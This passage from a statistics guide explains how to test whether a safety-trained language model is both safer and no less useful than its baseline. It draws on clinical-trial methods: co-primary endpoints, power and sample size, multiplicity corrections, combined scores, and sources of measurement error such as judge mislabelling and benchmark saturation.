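Requiring a model to pass both tests makes false claims rarer, but it also causes more true claims to fail. If the model has an 80% chance of passing each test when the joint claim is true, and the results are independent, it will pass both only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. If the results aren't independent, the figure can range from 60%, when the model never fails both tests together and the two 20% failure rates add up, to 80%, when it always fails both together.

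In a drug trial, the same patients provide both results, so the endpoints are usually correlated. Offen and colleagues calculate that a correlation of 0.5 between the two test statistics would raise the joint power from 64% to 69%, and a correlation of 0.8 would raise it to 73%. The developer in the running example can't expect this gain, because its harmful prompts and ordinary questions are separate samples, and drawing an unlucky set of questions doesn't make an unlucky set of prompts any more likely.

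For 80% joint power, the FDA suggests giving each test about 90% power, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Schultzberg and colleagues also get 90%, by dividing the acceptable 20% risk of failure equally between the two tests. Their method works whether or not the results are related, because the chance that at least one test fails can't exceed the sum of each test's chance of failing.

The developer also needs to know how many questions give a test the required power. Suppose a share *p* of questions is discordant and S truly loses ℓ. The standard error of a paired difference with *n* questions is then

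√((*p* − ℓ²) / *n*)

To pass, the estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above −*m*. The estimates vary around −ℓ, and 90% of them are higher than 1.28 standard errors below it. So for 90% power, the distance from −ℓ to −*m* has to be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 3.24² × (*p* − ℓ²) / (*m* − ℓ)²

With 10% of questions discordant, a margin of 2 points and no true loss, this is about 10.5 × 0.10 / 0.02², or 2,630 questions. The number rises quickly as the true loss approaches the margin:

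| True loss of accuracy | Questions needed for 90% power |
|---|---|
| None | 2,630 |
| 0.8 points | 7,300 |
| 1.5 points | 41,900 |

Developers who assume no loss of accuracy when planning a test will therefore often make it too small. If safety training usually reduces accuracy somewhat, they should plan for the loss they expect.

The same formula works for the safety test, with a margin of zero and the expected gain in place of *m* − ℓ. The next table assumes that S's true rate of complying with harmful prompts is 4 percentage points lower, that its true accuracy is no lower, and that 10% of items in each test are discordant.

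| Power of each test | Joint power | Harmful prompts | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 480 | 1,960 |
| 90% | 81% | 650 | 2,630 |
| 95% | 90% | 800 | 3,250 |

The safety test needs fewer items because it has to detect a gain of 4 points, while the usefulness test has to rule out a loss of only 2. The two tests don't need equal power to reach the same joint power of 90%. With about 1,130 safety prompts and 2,720 ordinary questions, the safety test would have 99% power and the usefulness test 91%. This plan would suit a developer whose ordinary questions are expensive to run or grade.

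The developer's actual test, with 1,000 prompts and 2,000 questions, had a joint power of about 79% if S truly lost no accuracy, but only about 39% if it lost 0.8 points. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the joint claim is false. With a 0.8-point loss, 4,000 questions would have raised the joint power to about 66%, and reaching 90% would have taken roughly 7,800.

Clinical trials also need larger samples when they must succeed on two endpoints. *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?* gives an example in which a trial with one primary endpoint needs 64 patients per group for 80% power, while a trial with two co-primary endpoints needs 83, about 30% more. If the disease is rare, finding the extra patients may be impossible. A model developer can usually write or buy more test questions, so it has less reason to ask for a more lenient rule.

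### The argument that the rule is too strict

The economists Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) object in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”* that the FDA's rule can be much stricter than it appears. If a drug has no effect on either of two independent endpoints, the chance that it passes both tests is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.06%, far below the 2.5% that regulators accept for a single endpoint. Testing each endpoint at a level of about 0.158 would raise that chance to 2.5%, because 0.158 × 0.158 ≈ 0.025, and effective drugs would pass much more often. Niehaus and colleagues add that the right level depends on how closely the tests are related. Dickson, Durrant and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases* and calculate that two endpoints with a correlation of 0.3 could each be tested at a one-sided level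 of about 0.11.

This change would reverse the verdict on S. The p-value for S's usefulness is 0.045, well below 0.158, so the developer could make the joint claim with its existing results. The usefulness test would also need only about 1,750 questions, instead of 3,250, to have 95% power when there is no true loss.

But the higher level keeps the error rate at 2.5% only if both parts of the claim are false. Suppose S is much safer but loses the full 2 points of accuracy. S is then almost certain to pass the safety test, so the false joint claim would be accepted almost every time S passes the usefulness test, which would happen about 16% of the time.

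| What is true of S | Chance of a false joint claim at 0.025 per test | At 0.158 per test |
|---|---|---|
| No safer, and loses the full margin | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| Much safer, but loses the full margin | 2.5% | 15.8% |
| No safer, but clearly as useful | 2.5% | 15.8% |

Offen and colleagues show that the error rate with two co-primary endpoints is always highest in cases like the last two, where one effect is very large and the other is zero. For safety training, the second row is also the most worrying case. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is likely to work, and the main risk is that it will reduce usefulness too much. Safety and usefulness often move in opposite directions, unlike two symptoms of the same disease, which may tend to improve together.

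Niehaus and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA's rule is right for assurance about each endpoint separately. They are concerned with the overall rate of mistaken approvals, and they are right that under that rule the average rate will be below 2.5% if some of the false claims are false on both parts. Suppose half of all false joint claims come from models like the one in the first row and half from models like the one in the second. The standard rule would then accept about 1.3% of them and the 0.158 rule about 9%. A level of 0.048 per test would make the average 2.5%. S, with a p-value of 0.045, would narrowly pass at that level, but only because of an unchecked assumption about other models.

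Offen and colleagues also want regulators to consider modest increases, though they would rather reduce the number of co-primary endpoints. The FDA considers any increase "not acceptable" because it would weaken the evidence for each separate effect. That reason also applies to the joint claim, because someone who reads that S is no less useful than B will expect the evidence for this to meet the usual standard, whatever the evidence about safety.

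### Combined scores

Another way to avoid having to pass both tests is to combine safety and usefulness into one score. Suppose safety training raises a model's safety score from 80 to 95 and lowers its usefulness score from 70 to 62. The average rises from 75 to 78.5. A paper could report this as an overall improvement even though the model now fails 8 more tasks in every 100.

The harmonic mean of a safety score *A* and a usefulness score *U*, 2*AU*/(*A* + *U*), gives more weight to the lower score. In this example it still rises, from 74.7 to 75.0. Usefulness could fall by 8.5 points before the harmonic mean declined, and by 15 points before the average did.

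*One Model, Two Modes* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) uses the harmonic mean of a safety score and a usefulness score to evaluate DuoAlign, a training method for models that process both images and text. Users can switch these models between answering directly and reasoning first. The safety score is the share of harmful inputs that a model handles safely in both modes, and the usefulness score is the share of suspicious-looking but harmless requests that it refuses in neither mode. The table compares DuoAlign with three of the other safety methods tested, for one model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the harder of two sets of harmful inputs.

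| Version | Harmful inputs handled safely | Harmless requests answered | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.5% | 86.5% | 63.5 | 55.1 |
| ECSO | 43.9% | 86.2% | 65.1 | 58.1 |
| DuoAlign | 67.6% | 81.6% | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| MIRage | 79.6% | 59.5% | 69.6 | 68.1 |
| VLGuard | 91.7% | 3.7% | 47.7 | 7.1 |

Wang and colleagues chose the harmonic mean to penalise a model that becomes safe by refusing almost everything, and it does. VLGuard's score is very low even though its safety is the best in the table. But the harmonic mean can still rise when a model answers fewer harmless requests. MIRage's is 13 points higher than the original model's, although the share of harmless requests it answers is 27 points lower. DuoAlign's is 18.9 points higher, although its share is 4.9 points lower. On the two other models in the study, DuoAlign raised the harmonic mean by 19.2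 and 14.5 points while the share of harmless requests answered fell by 7.6 and 6.4 points.

These results could justify choosing DuoAlign over the other methods, and Wang and colleagues openly report the fall in answered requests. But the results don't support a claim that the model became safer without refusing more harmless requests. Only ECSO stayed close to the original model on that measure, losing 0.3 points. Its safety gain of 3.4 points corresponds to about 13 of the 384 harmful inputs, so it might not pass a test for superiority.

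Every combined score determines how much lost usefulness a gain in safety can offset. With a simple average, a one-point gain in safety offsets a one-point loss in usefulness. With a harmonic mean, it offsets a loss of about (*U*/*A*)² points, where *U* is the usefulness score and *A* is the safety score, so the tradeoff depends on where the model starts. For the original Qwen model on the harder inputs, the offset is (86.5/40.5)², or about 4.6 points. On the easier set, where the same model handled 62.2% of harmful inputs safely, it is about 1.9 points. The harmless requests are identical in both cases, and refusing one causes users the same trouble, but the harmonic mean weights a refusal differently only because the researchers used a different set of harmful inputs.

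Dickson and colleagues recommend a global statistical test, which combines the evidence from several endpoints. They describe it as testing an AVERAGE hypothesis, that the treatment works on average, whereas co-primary endpoints test an AND hypothesis, that it works on every endpoint. For two independent endpoints, the global test divides each estimate by its standard error, adds the results and divides the sum by √2. For S, the safety gain is 4.03 standard errors and the change in accuracy is −1.13, so the combined result is (4.03 − 1.13)/√2 = 2.05, which is significant because it is above 1.96.

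Under the global test, S would therefore count as better overall, even though its measured accuracy fell. In simulations, Dickson and colleagues found that the test was more powerful than co-primary endpoints when a treatment affected both outcomes equally. It was also more likely to give a significant result when only one outcome improved. That can be useful in a small trial of a rare disease, where a treatment is expected to affect every symptom but nobody knows which measurement will best detect the effect. In a test of the joint claim, however, strong evidence about safety could make up for a lack of evidence about usefulness.

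The FDA has the same concern about composite endpoints, which count any of several events, such as a heart attack or death, as one outcome. These endpoints work reasonably well when the events are about equally important. But a drug could improve the composite by reducing the less serious events while increasing the more serious ones. The agency therefore considers it always necessary to examine the components.

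### Trade-off plots

A trade-off plot keeps the two results separate by showing each model as a point, with usefulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. A model dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. In the table above, no safety method dominates the original model, because all of them answer fewer harmless requests. Neither DuoAlign nor MIRage dominates the other, because MIRage is safer and DuoAlign answers more harmless requests. Choosing between them requires a judgment about how much each kind of failure matters. A combined score would include that judgment without making it explicit.

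Plots are also helpful when a developer can adjust the strength of a safety method. Each setting gives a point, and the points form a curve. The developer can then compare two methods at the same level of safety, which is fairer than comparing a strong setting of one with a weak setting of the other.

But the points don't show sampling error, so a gap between two models may be due to chance. The developer can show the joint claim on such a plot by putting the baseline at zero and plotting the changes. The claim is true in the region where safety has improved and usefulness has fallen by less than 2 points. The two 95% intervals for S form a rectangle around its point, and the data support the joint claim only if the whole rectangle lies inside that region. The rectangle for S extends 0.19 points past the limit on lost usefulness, so the data don't support the claim.

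If the two results are independent, the rectangle contains both true values only about 90% of the time, because 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. A developer who wanted to state both changes with 95% confidence would need wider intervals. Testing the joint claim doesn't require wider intervals. If the claim is false, at least one true value lies outside the region where the claim holds, and the chance that the interval for that value still falls entirely inside the region is at most 2.5%.

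### When it makes sense to weigh safety against usefulness

Deciding whether to release S requires weighing the gain in safety against any loss in usefulness, which is a different question from whether S is no less useful. Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, similarly argued that judging whether two drugs are equivalent is a decision and not purely a matter of inference from data. He proposed replacing significance tests with decision analysis, which accounts for the losses that follow from each possible choice, and found that its results could differ seriously from those of the usual tests.

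Suppose, as before, that one request in 1,000 is harmful. At the measured rates, S gives about 200 more wrong answers for each harmful answer it prevents. If the true values were at the unfavourable ends of both intervals (a safety gain of 2.06 points and a loss of 2.19 points), the number would be about 1,060. Someone who considers one harmful answer as bad as 5,000 wrong ones should prefer S even in this case. For someone who would accept only 50 wrong answers to prevent one harmful answer, even the measured trade is poor. Someone who would accept 500 might reasonably want more data before deciding.

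This calculation does not require showing that S is no less useful. The developer could have good reasons to release S even if it fails the test of the joint claim, and an organisation with very demanding users could have good reasons to reject a model that passes. Weighing is a legitimate way of deciding on release if the developer states its exchange rate before seeing the results and says who chose it. The developer should also show whether other reasonable rates would change the decision.

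The developer should then claim that the model is safer but possibly less useful, and report both changes with their intervals. For S, the developer could write: "S complied with 4.0 points fewer harmful prompts than B (95% interval 2.1 to 5.9). It answered 0.8 points fewer questions correctly, and the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 0.6."

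## Handling many benchmarks

The developer in the running example used one safety test and one usefulness test, but most papers report several of each. With more tests, random variation is more likely to produce a false claim or block a true one, depending on what the developer wants to claim.

A developer might claim that S is "safer on at least one benchmark". If S is no safer on any of them, it still has a 2.5% chance of passing each test. With three independent benchmarks, its chance of passing at least one test is 1 − 0.975³, or 7.3%. With ten, the chance is about 22%, according to the FDA. The developer therefore has to make each test stricter to keep the overall type I error rate at 2.5%.

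The claim that S is "no worse on any benchmark" needs no such correction. Every non-inferiority test has to pass, so, as with two endpoints, adding tests can't push the rate of false claims above 2.5%. But each added test lowers the overall power. Ten independent tests with 90% power each will all pass only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time, or 11% of the time if each has 80% power.

A developer could also make a separate claim about each benchmark. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that claims about individual hypotheses need no correction, even when one study makes many of them. This is right for each claim taken alone, because if S is no safer on benchmark A, the chance of wrongly concluding that it is safer remains 2.5%, whatever happens on benchmark B. But a paper that tests ten benchmarks and bases its headline on the two that passed is making an "at least one" claim.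 The European Medicines Agency's guideline *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002) traces the problem to the opportunity to choose the most favourable of several results. A developer can report uncorrected results for every benchmark in a table, but a headline based on the successes needs a correction.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni method divides the error rate by the number of tests. With six safety benchmarks, each p-value has to be below 0.025/6, or 0.00417. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the six separate chances, which is 2.5%.

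Holm's method starts with the same threshold but relaxes it after each success. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.025/6, the next with 0.025/5 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Bonferroni | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.00417 | 0.00417 | Safer | Safer |
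| 0.0045 | 0.00417 | 0.00500 | Not shown | Safer |
| 0.006 | 0.00417 | 0.00625 | Not shown | Safer |
| 0.015 | 0.00417 | 0.00833 | Not shown | Not shown; stop |
| 0.1 | 0.00417 | – | Not shown | Not shown |
| 0.2 | 0.00417 | – | Not shown | Not shown |

Holm supports three claims and Bonferroni only one. Without any correction, the developer would have claimed four.

Holm gains its extra successes while still keeping the chance of any false claim to at most 2.5%. Suppose S is no safer on three of the six benchmarks. Before Holm accepts its first false claim, it can have accepted at most the three true ones, so at least three tests remain and the threshold is at most 0.025/3. The chance that any of the three false claims has a p-value that small is at most 3 × 0.025/3, or 2.5%.

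Holm's drawback is that it has no simple matching confidence intervals. With Bonferroni, the developer can widen every interval by the same factor (for six tests, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.64). Schultzberg and colleagues prefer Bonferroni at Spotify for this reason and because it makes sample sizes easier to plan.

Hochberg's method uses Holm's thresholds but starts with the largest p-value. Once a p-value meets its threshold, that claim and all those with smaller p-values are accepted. With two p-values of 0.020 and 0.024, Holm's method accepts neither claim because 0.020 is above 0.0125, while Hochberg's accepts both because 0.024 is below 0.025. The FDA cautions that Hochberg's method can exceed the intended error rate when the tests are negatively correlated.

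### How many comparisons to count

The effect of a correction for multiple comparisons depends on how many comparisons the developer includes. The paper introducing *evalci*, a Python library for comparing models, gives an example using the published MMLU scores of nine models. Ranking nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons, so the paper applied Holm's method to all 36, at a two-sided level of 5%. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after the correction: GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead of 1.3 points over Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B's lead of 1.0 over Nemotron-4 340B, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 over GPT-4o. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so gaps of about a point can remain uncertain even on a very large benchmark.

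All three gaps had a corrected p-value of 0.065. Uncorrected p-values calculated from the published scores are about 0.02 to 0.03, so the gaps would have been significant without the correction. Someone who had planned from the start to compare only Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o would not have needed the correction.

Only total scores were public, so the paper couldn't compare the models question by question. By Wang's rule of thumb, pairing the results this way would have cut the standard errors by about 30%, and all three gaps would probably have been significant after correction. A developer who worries about losing statistical power to a correction may gain more from pairing than from a more sophisticated correction.

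### Fixed sequences and gatekeeping

A developer who fixes the order of the tests in advance can avoid dividing the error rate among them. In fixed-sequence testing, each test uses the full 2.5%, but the developer moves to the next test only if the previous one passed. *Assessing the Noninferiority of a Rhythm and Language Training Serious Game*, the protocol for a trial of a game for children with dyslexia, uses this method for its secondary endpoints.

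The order matters a great deal. With the six p-values above, the developer could claim four successes if the four smallest came first, but none if the benchmark with a p-value of 0.1 came first. The FDA gives an example in which the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the second 0.001. The second result doesn't count, because counting it would restore the extra chance of error that the fixed order removed.

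Developers commonly show that S is non-inferior on a benchmark and then check the same interval for superiority. This needs no planning, and *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials, explains that it carries no statistical penalty. With several benchmarks, however, an "at least one" claim needs a correction. A developer makes such a claim if it finds S non-inferior on all five capability benchmarks, looks for any on which S has improved, and then adds "and even better at coding".

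Gatekeeping applies the same idea to groups of tests. In serial gatekeeping, every test in the first group must pass before the developer examines the second group. The developer could put the joint claim in the first group and possible capability gains in the second. If the joint claim succeeds, the developer can test the gains with Holm's method at the full 2.5% level. If it fails, the developer can't claim any gains.

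In parallel gatekeeping, one success in the first group is enough to allow testing of the second, but only the error rate assigned to the successful tests carries over. If the developer tests three safety benchmarks at 0.0083 each and two pass, a total of 0.0167 is available for the second group.

### When the false discovery rate is enough

Bonferroni, Holm and gatekeeping limit the chance of making even one false claim. Controlling the false discovery rate instead limits the expected share of false claims among those the developer makes. The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, compares the smallest of *m* p-values with *q*/*m*, the next with 2*q*/*m* and so on, where *q* is the acceptable share. It then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold and accepts that claim and every claim with a smaller p-value. With *q* = 0.025 and the six p-values above, the fourth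 is the largest that meets its threshold (0.0167), so the method accepts four claims.

Controlling the false discovery rate suits exploratory screening. If a developer screens 200 categories of prompts for changes in refusals and flags 40 with *q* at 10%, about four of the flags may be false. That error rate is reasonable if someone will follow up each flag.

Controlling the false discovery rate isn't enough for the joint claim, because the false discoveries could include the result the claim depends on. The developer could also weaken the standard by adding easy benchmarks. Suppose it keeps the six benchmarks above and adds 94 that S is certain to pass. The thresholds for the six doubtful results are then 0.0238 to 0.025, almost the same as with no correction. Under Holm's method, the smallest of the six p-values would still have to be below 0.025/6.

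### Spotify's decision rule

Under the rule that Schultzberg and colleagues published in 2024, Spotify releases a product change only if at least one success metric is superior and every guardrail metric is non-inferior, meaning that it has not fallen by more than its margin. According to Spotify's *What is Multi-Metric Decision Making?*, the company rolls back 42% of experiments after guardrail regressions.

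With *S* success metrics and *G* guardrails, the rule tests each success metric at *α*/*S* and each guardrail at the full *α*. The chance of releasing a change is then at most *α* if no success metric has improved or if any guardrail has fallen by its margin or more.

The rule also corrects for type II errors, which are failures to support a true claim. If the acceptable risk of such a failure is *β*, each test needs a power of 1 − *β*/(*G* + 1), so that the separate risks add up to *β*. The divisor is *G* + 1 because each of the *G* guardrails is a requirement, and the success metrics together count as one more, since a single success among them is enough.

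Schultzberg and colleagues simulated experiments with five success metrics and five guardrails, aiming for 80% power. When the metrics were independent and the change deserved release, designs without the type II correction led to approval 26% to 32% of the time, compared with 86% for designs with it.

Suppose our developer uses three safety benchmarks as success metrics and five capability benchmarks as guardrails. Each safety test has a level of 0.025/3 = 0.0083, and each capability test 0.025. For 80% joint power, every test needs a power of 1 − 0.20/6, or 96.7%. If 10% of items are discordant, the true safety gain is 4 points, there is no true loss of capability and the margin is 2 points, the developer needs about 1,100 prompts per safety benchmark and 3,600 questions per capability benchmark. With 80% power per test, it would need only about 1,960 questions per capability benchmark,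 but all five would pass just 33% of the time.

Many benchmarks are much smaller than that. HumanEval, the programming test, has 164 problems. If 10% of them are discordant, the interval extends almost 5 points on either side of the estimate, so S would have to score about 3 points higher than B to pass with a 2-point margin. Such a test can't serve as a guardrail unless users would accept a much wider margin. The developer could find more problems of the same kind or leave programming out of the claim.

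When the success metrics are safety benchmarks, S could meet the rule's "superior on at least one" requirement by becoming better at refusing to help with weapons, even if it became much worse at resisting manipulation. A developer that wants to say "safer" without naming a benchmark should also require non-inferiority on all three safety benchmarks, with a margin for each. That makes eight guardrails, still tested at 2.5% each, and raises the power required of each test to 97.8%.

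### How corrections can hide losses

Many papers test each benchmark for a significant loss and report that none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Correction makes a paper more cautious when a significant result would support the author's claim. But when the tests look for losses, reducing false positives also leaves more real losses undetected, which makes it easier to claim that the model is no less useful.

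Suppose S truly loses 2 points on one of twelve benchmarks, each with 2,000 questions, of which 10% are discordant. A one-sided test for a loss at the 5% level has an 88% chance of detecting it. With a Bonferroni correction for twelve tests, the chance falls to 58%. Adding benchmarks would look more thorough but would lower the chance further.

In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four models to favour either logic or personal values in their decisions, then checked whether the training had affected capability. Two versions of each model and three benchmarks gave 24 comparisons. Before correction, four changes were significant at the 5% level, three of them losses. After a two-sided Holm correction, only one loss remained significant, a fall of 2.25 points on BoolQ, a reading test with yes/no questions.

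The other two losses were both 0.85 points. Their p-values were 0.0023 and 0.0033 before correction, and 0.053 and 0.073 after it. The first was also on BoolQ, which Liu and colleagues analysed separately to allow for questions that share a passage. In that analysis the evidence for the loss was slightly weaker (uncorrected p = 0.0030), but the loss became significant (corrected p = 0.021) because there were only eight comparisons to correct for.

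Liu and colleagues also ran one-sided tests for losses, with a separate correction, and detected all three losses. They warn against treating small changes as proof of equal capability. EMEA calls a correction "counterproductive" when many tests are used to flag possible harm.

Leaving out the correction creates the opposite problem, too many false alarms. If S has lost nothing on any of twelve benchmarks, at least one of twelve independent tests at the 5% level will still show a significant loss 46% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46. A developer who abandoned a safety method after every false alarm would reject many good ones. A critic could also find a "significant loss" in almost any model by running enough tests.

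The developer can use the uncorrected results to flag benchmarks, then retest those with new questions. The chance that any of the twelve would be wrongly flagged both times is about 3%. Passing this check still wouldn't show that S is no worse.

A non-inferiority test avoids the dilemma because the developer must rule out an unacceptable loss on every benchmark, which requires no correction. With a 2-point margin, four of the 24 comparisons by Liu and colleagues would fail. One is the 2.25-point loss on BoolQ. The other three are on a 1,300-question mathematics benchmark, and none of those changes was close to significant in an ordinary test. The two disputed losses of 0.85 points would pass, because neither interval extends below −1.4 points.

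Spotify lets its teams choose the weaker check, which monitors a guardrail metric only for significant deterioration. *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* explains that this check doesn't increase the sample size an experiment needs. The sample size stays the same because the check doesn't require evidence that the metric held up. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the option as practical, since it saves teams from setting a margin. That may be reasonable for a company that wants to catch major failures across thousands of experiments, but the check can't support a claim that a model is "no less useful".

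### Averaging benchmarks

Averaging turns many capability tests into one and gives a more precise result. But a large loss on one benchmark can disappear behind small gains on the others:

| Benchmark | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.0 |
| General knowledge | +1.2 |
| Reading | +0.8 |
| Science | +1.0 |
| Programming | −6.0 |
| **Average** | **−0.4** |

If each benchmark has 2,000 questions and 10% are discordant, the interval for the average runs from about −1.0 to +0.2. S would easily pass a test with a 2-point margin on the average, although it fails six more programming tasks in every 100. With five benchmarks, that margin allows S to lose almost 10 points on one if the others don't change.

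An average can still be the right measure. If the benchmarks match the tasks users bring, and each benchmark is weighted by how often users bring that kind of task, the average estimates the change in the share of all tasks that S gets right, though not the change for a user who only writes code.

For composite endpoints in medicine, EMEA suggests planning in advance how large a harm to the more serious components the trial will be able to rule out. A developer could similarly require the average to stay within 2 points and each benchmark within 4. Neither condition needs a correction. About 930 capability questions per benchmark, or roughly 4,700 in total instead of 18,000, would then be enough for 80% joint power, if S has lost nothing and the safety tests have the power they need. The developer would have to justify the 4-point limit by asking the users of each kind of task, and state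 both limits in the claim.

### Languages and other subgroups

The same problem arises within a single benchmark when its questions cover several languages, subjects or groups of users. If the 2,000 questions are spread evenly over 20 languages, a 10-point loss in one language lowers the overall score by only half a point. With 100 questions per language, the interval for each language's change extends about 6 points in either direction, so the developer can't rule out a serious loss in any of them.

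The developer would need about 99% power in each of the 20 languages to have 80% power to show that S is no less useful in all of them. With a 2-point margin, that takes around 4,600 questions per language, or 92,000 in total. Few developers will have that many, so most should claim non-inferiority for the whole mix of languages, publish the interval for each language, and treat apparent losses as reasons to investigate.

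Developers can also use subgroups to rescue a failed result, because one of 20 languages will often look good by chance. EMEA considers it highly unlikely that regulators would accept a benefit in a subgroup when the trial shows no significant effect overall. It is much more willing to act on signs of harm. If a drug appears to harm one group of patients and nobody can convincingly explain the result away, regulators may exclude that group from the licence until more data are available. A developer that finds a large unexplained loss in Korean could likewise state that its claim doesn't extend to Korean.

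## Checking that the test could have detected a loss

S could pass every usefulness test because the tests are bad at detecting differences between models. Suppose a bug in the developer's software sends every question to B, whichever model the developer selects. The two sets of scores would be almost identical, and with enough questions S would pass at any reasonable margin.

Drug regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) explains why non-inferiority trials depend on it. Without assay sensitivity, a superiority trial fails to show that a good drug works, but a non-inferiority trial may conclude that a useless drug works. A trial that finds a difference has proved that it can detect one, while a trial that finds two treatments similar usually contains no such proof.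 In the running example, the 4-point fall in harmful compliance is evidence that the safety test can distinguish S from B, but the usefulness results contain no similar evidence that the usefulness test could have detected a loss.

*Through the looking glass* says that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". It gives the example of a trial whose randomisation is so faulty that half the patients in each group get the new drug and half get the old one. The groups do equally well, so the trial will probably "show" non-inferiority however bad the new drug is.

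Some mistakes make non-inferiority harder to show, because they add random variation and widen the interval. The dangerous ones shrink the difference itself. The FDA lists several for drug trials, and most have a parallel in model testing:

| Flaw in a drug trial | Parallel in a model test |
|---|---|
| Patients don't take the drug | The developer forgets to switch on S's new safety filter |
| Patients would recover anyway | Both models answer nearly every question correctly |
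| Patients can't respond to the drug | Both models fail nearly every question |
| Other medicines interfere | A search tool supplies knowledge that S has lost |
| Doctors misclassify outcomes | A judge mislabels answers |

### Random judge errors

Suppose safety training lowers a model's true accuracy from 70% to 67%, and a judge mislabels 15% of answers at random, whether they are right or wrong. The judge then marks 0.85 × 70% + 0.15 × 30% = 64.0% of the baseline's answers correct and 61.9% of the changed model's, so the measured loss is 2.1 points instead of 3. In general, an error rate of *e* multiplies the difference by 1 − 2*e*, here 0.7. With an error rate of 20%, the measured loss would be 1.8 points, which is inside the 2-point margin.

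*Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the same effect in trials that classify each patient as responding or not, provided the errors are equally common in both groups.

Random judge errors also widen the interval, which gives a small test some protection against wrongly passing S. If 10% of questions are truly discordant, independent judge errors raise the apparent share to about 30%. With 2,000 questions, the interval then extends 2.4 points on either side of the estimate instead of 1.4. A larger test removes this protection by narrowing the interval, but the errors still shrink the measured difference. If S truly loses exactly 2 points, it should pass 2.5% of the time. With the faulty judge, it would pass about 7% of the time with 2,000 questions and 34% with 20,000.

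The developer can estimate the judge's error rate, *e*, by having people check a sample of its labels. If the errors are random, dividing the estimated difference and both ends of its interval by 1 − 2*e* restores the original scale. The corrected interval is wider, so the developer needs more questions to detect the same loss.

### Questions that can't show a loss

When accuracy is near 100%, most questions are so easy that a slightly damaged model still gets them right. The next table uses the NIST report's statistical model of ability and difficulty and assumes that all questions are equally difficult. In every row, ability falls by the same amount, enough to lower an accuracy of 70% to 67%.

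| Baseline accuracy | Measured loss |
|---|---|
| 98% | 0.3 points |
| 90% | 1.3 points |
| 70% | 3.0 points |
| 50% | 3.5 points |
| 10% | 1.2 points |
| 2% | 0.3 points |

With a 2-point margin, this damage would be acceptable on the very easy and very hard tests but not on those in the middle. The small loss at 98% is evidence about easy questions, but not much evidence about the harder ones users may ask.

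Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the best score with the fifth best on each of 60 benchmarks. It divided the gap by its standard error and converted the result into an index from 0 to 1. Saturation was high for 15 benchmarks and very high for another 14.

A benchmark that the index counts as saturated can still be useful for comparing S with B. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, the index replaces the number of questions with its square root, so it treats a 2,000-question test as if it had about 45. If the top model scored 91% and the fifth 89%, that test would count as very highly saturated, although a paired comparison on 2,000 questions can usually detect a 2-point gap. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks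 stayed in the same category, though their ranking changed little.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) instead calls a benchmark saturated if the gap between the top and median models is less than 5% of the possible score range. Both rules depend on which models the researchers include. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several leading models score above 90 on MMLU, and the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 omit it. A small model may still miss many MMLU questions, so the developer should check B's score before rejecting a benchmark.

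Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. If both models remember the answers to 30% of the questions, and S loses 3 points on the rest, the overall loss is again only 2.1 points. Safety training could also disturb the memorised answers, which would exaggerate the loss. Keeping the questions secret should reduce memorisation, but Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. This is weak evidence because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

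Faulty questions have a similar effect. If the official answer is wrong, both models usually lose the point however well they do. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions.

A short limit on answer length can also hide a loss. If the limit cuts both models off on the hardest questions, the test can't show that S has become worse at long reasoning. The developer should check how often B reaches the limit and raise the limit if this is common.

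The test also needs questions that the safety change could affect. A model trained to refuse dangerous chemistry requests may start refusing ordinary chemistry homework, but an arithmetic test would not detect this. For equivalence trials, the European Medicines Agency allows companies to study a more sensitive group of patients than the drug is meant for, because differences are easier to detect in that group. A developer could likewise add a separate set of harmless questions close to the subject of the safety training, with its own margin.

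### Signal and noise

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested which benchmarks give reliable comparisons during training. They defined a benchmark's signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. Its noise was the variation in one model's score over the last few checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), also divided by the average. For models with a billion parameters, scores on ARC Challenge, a science test, ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints.

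The researchers then took existing models trained on 25 different datasets and checked how often the better of two small models predicted the better of two larger ones. The ratio of signal to noise was a good guide to which benchmarks would predict well, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither signal nor noise was a good guide alone. Having more questions didn't always give a benchmark a better ratio. For example, 16 of the MMLU subject tests together had a higher ratio than the full set.

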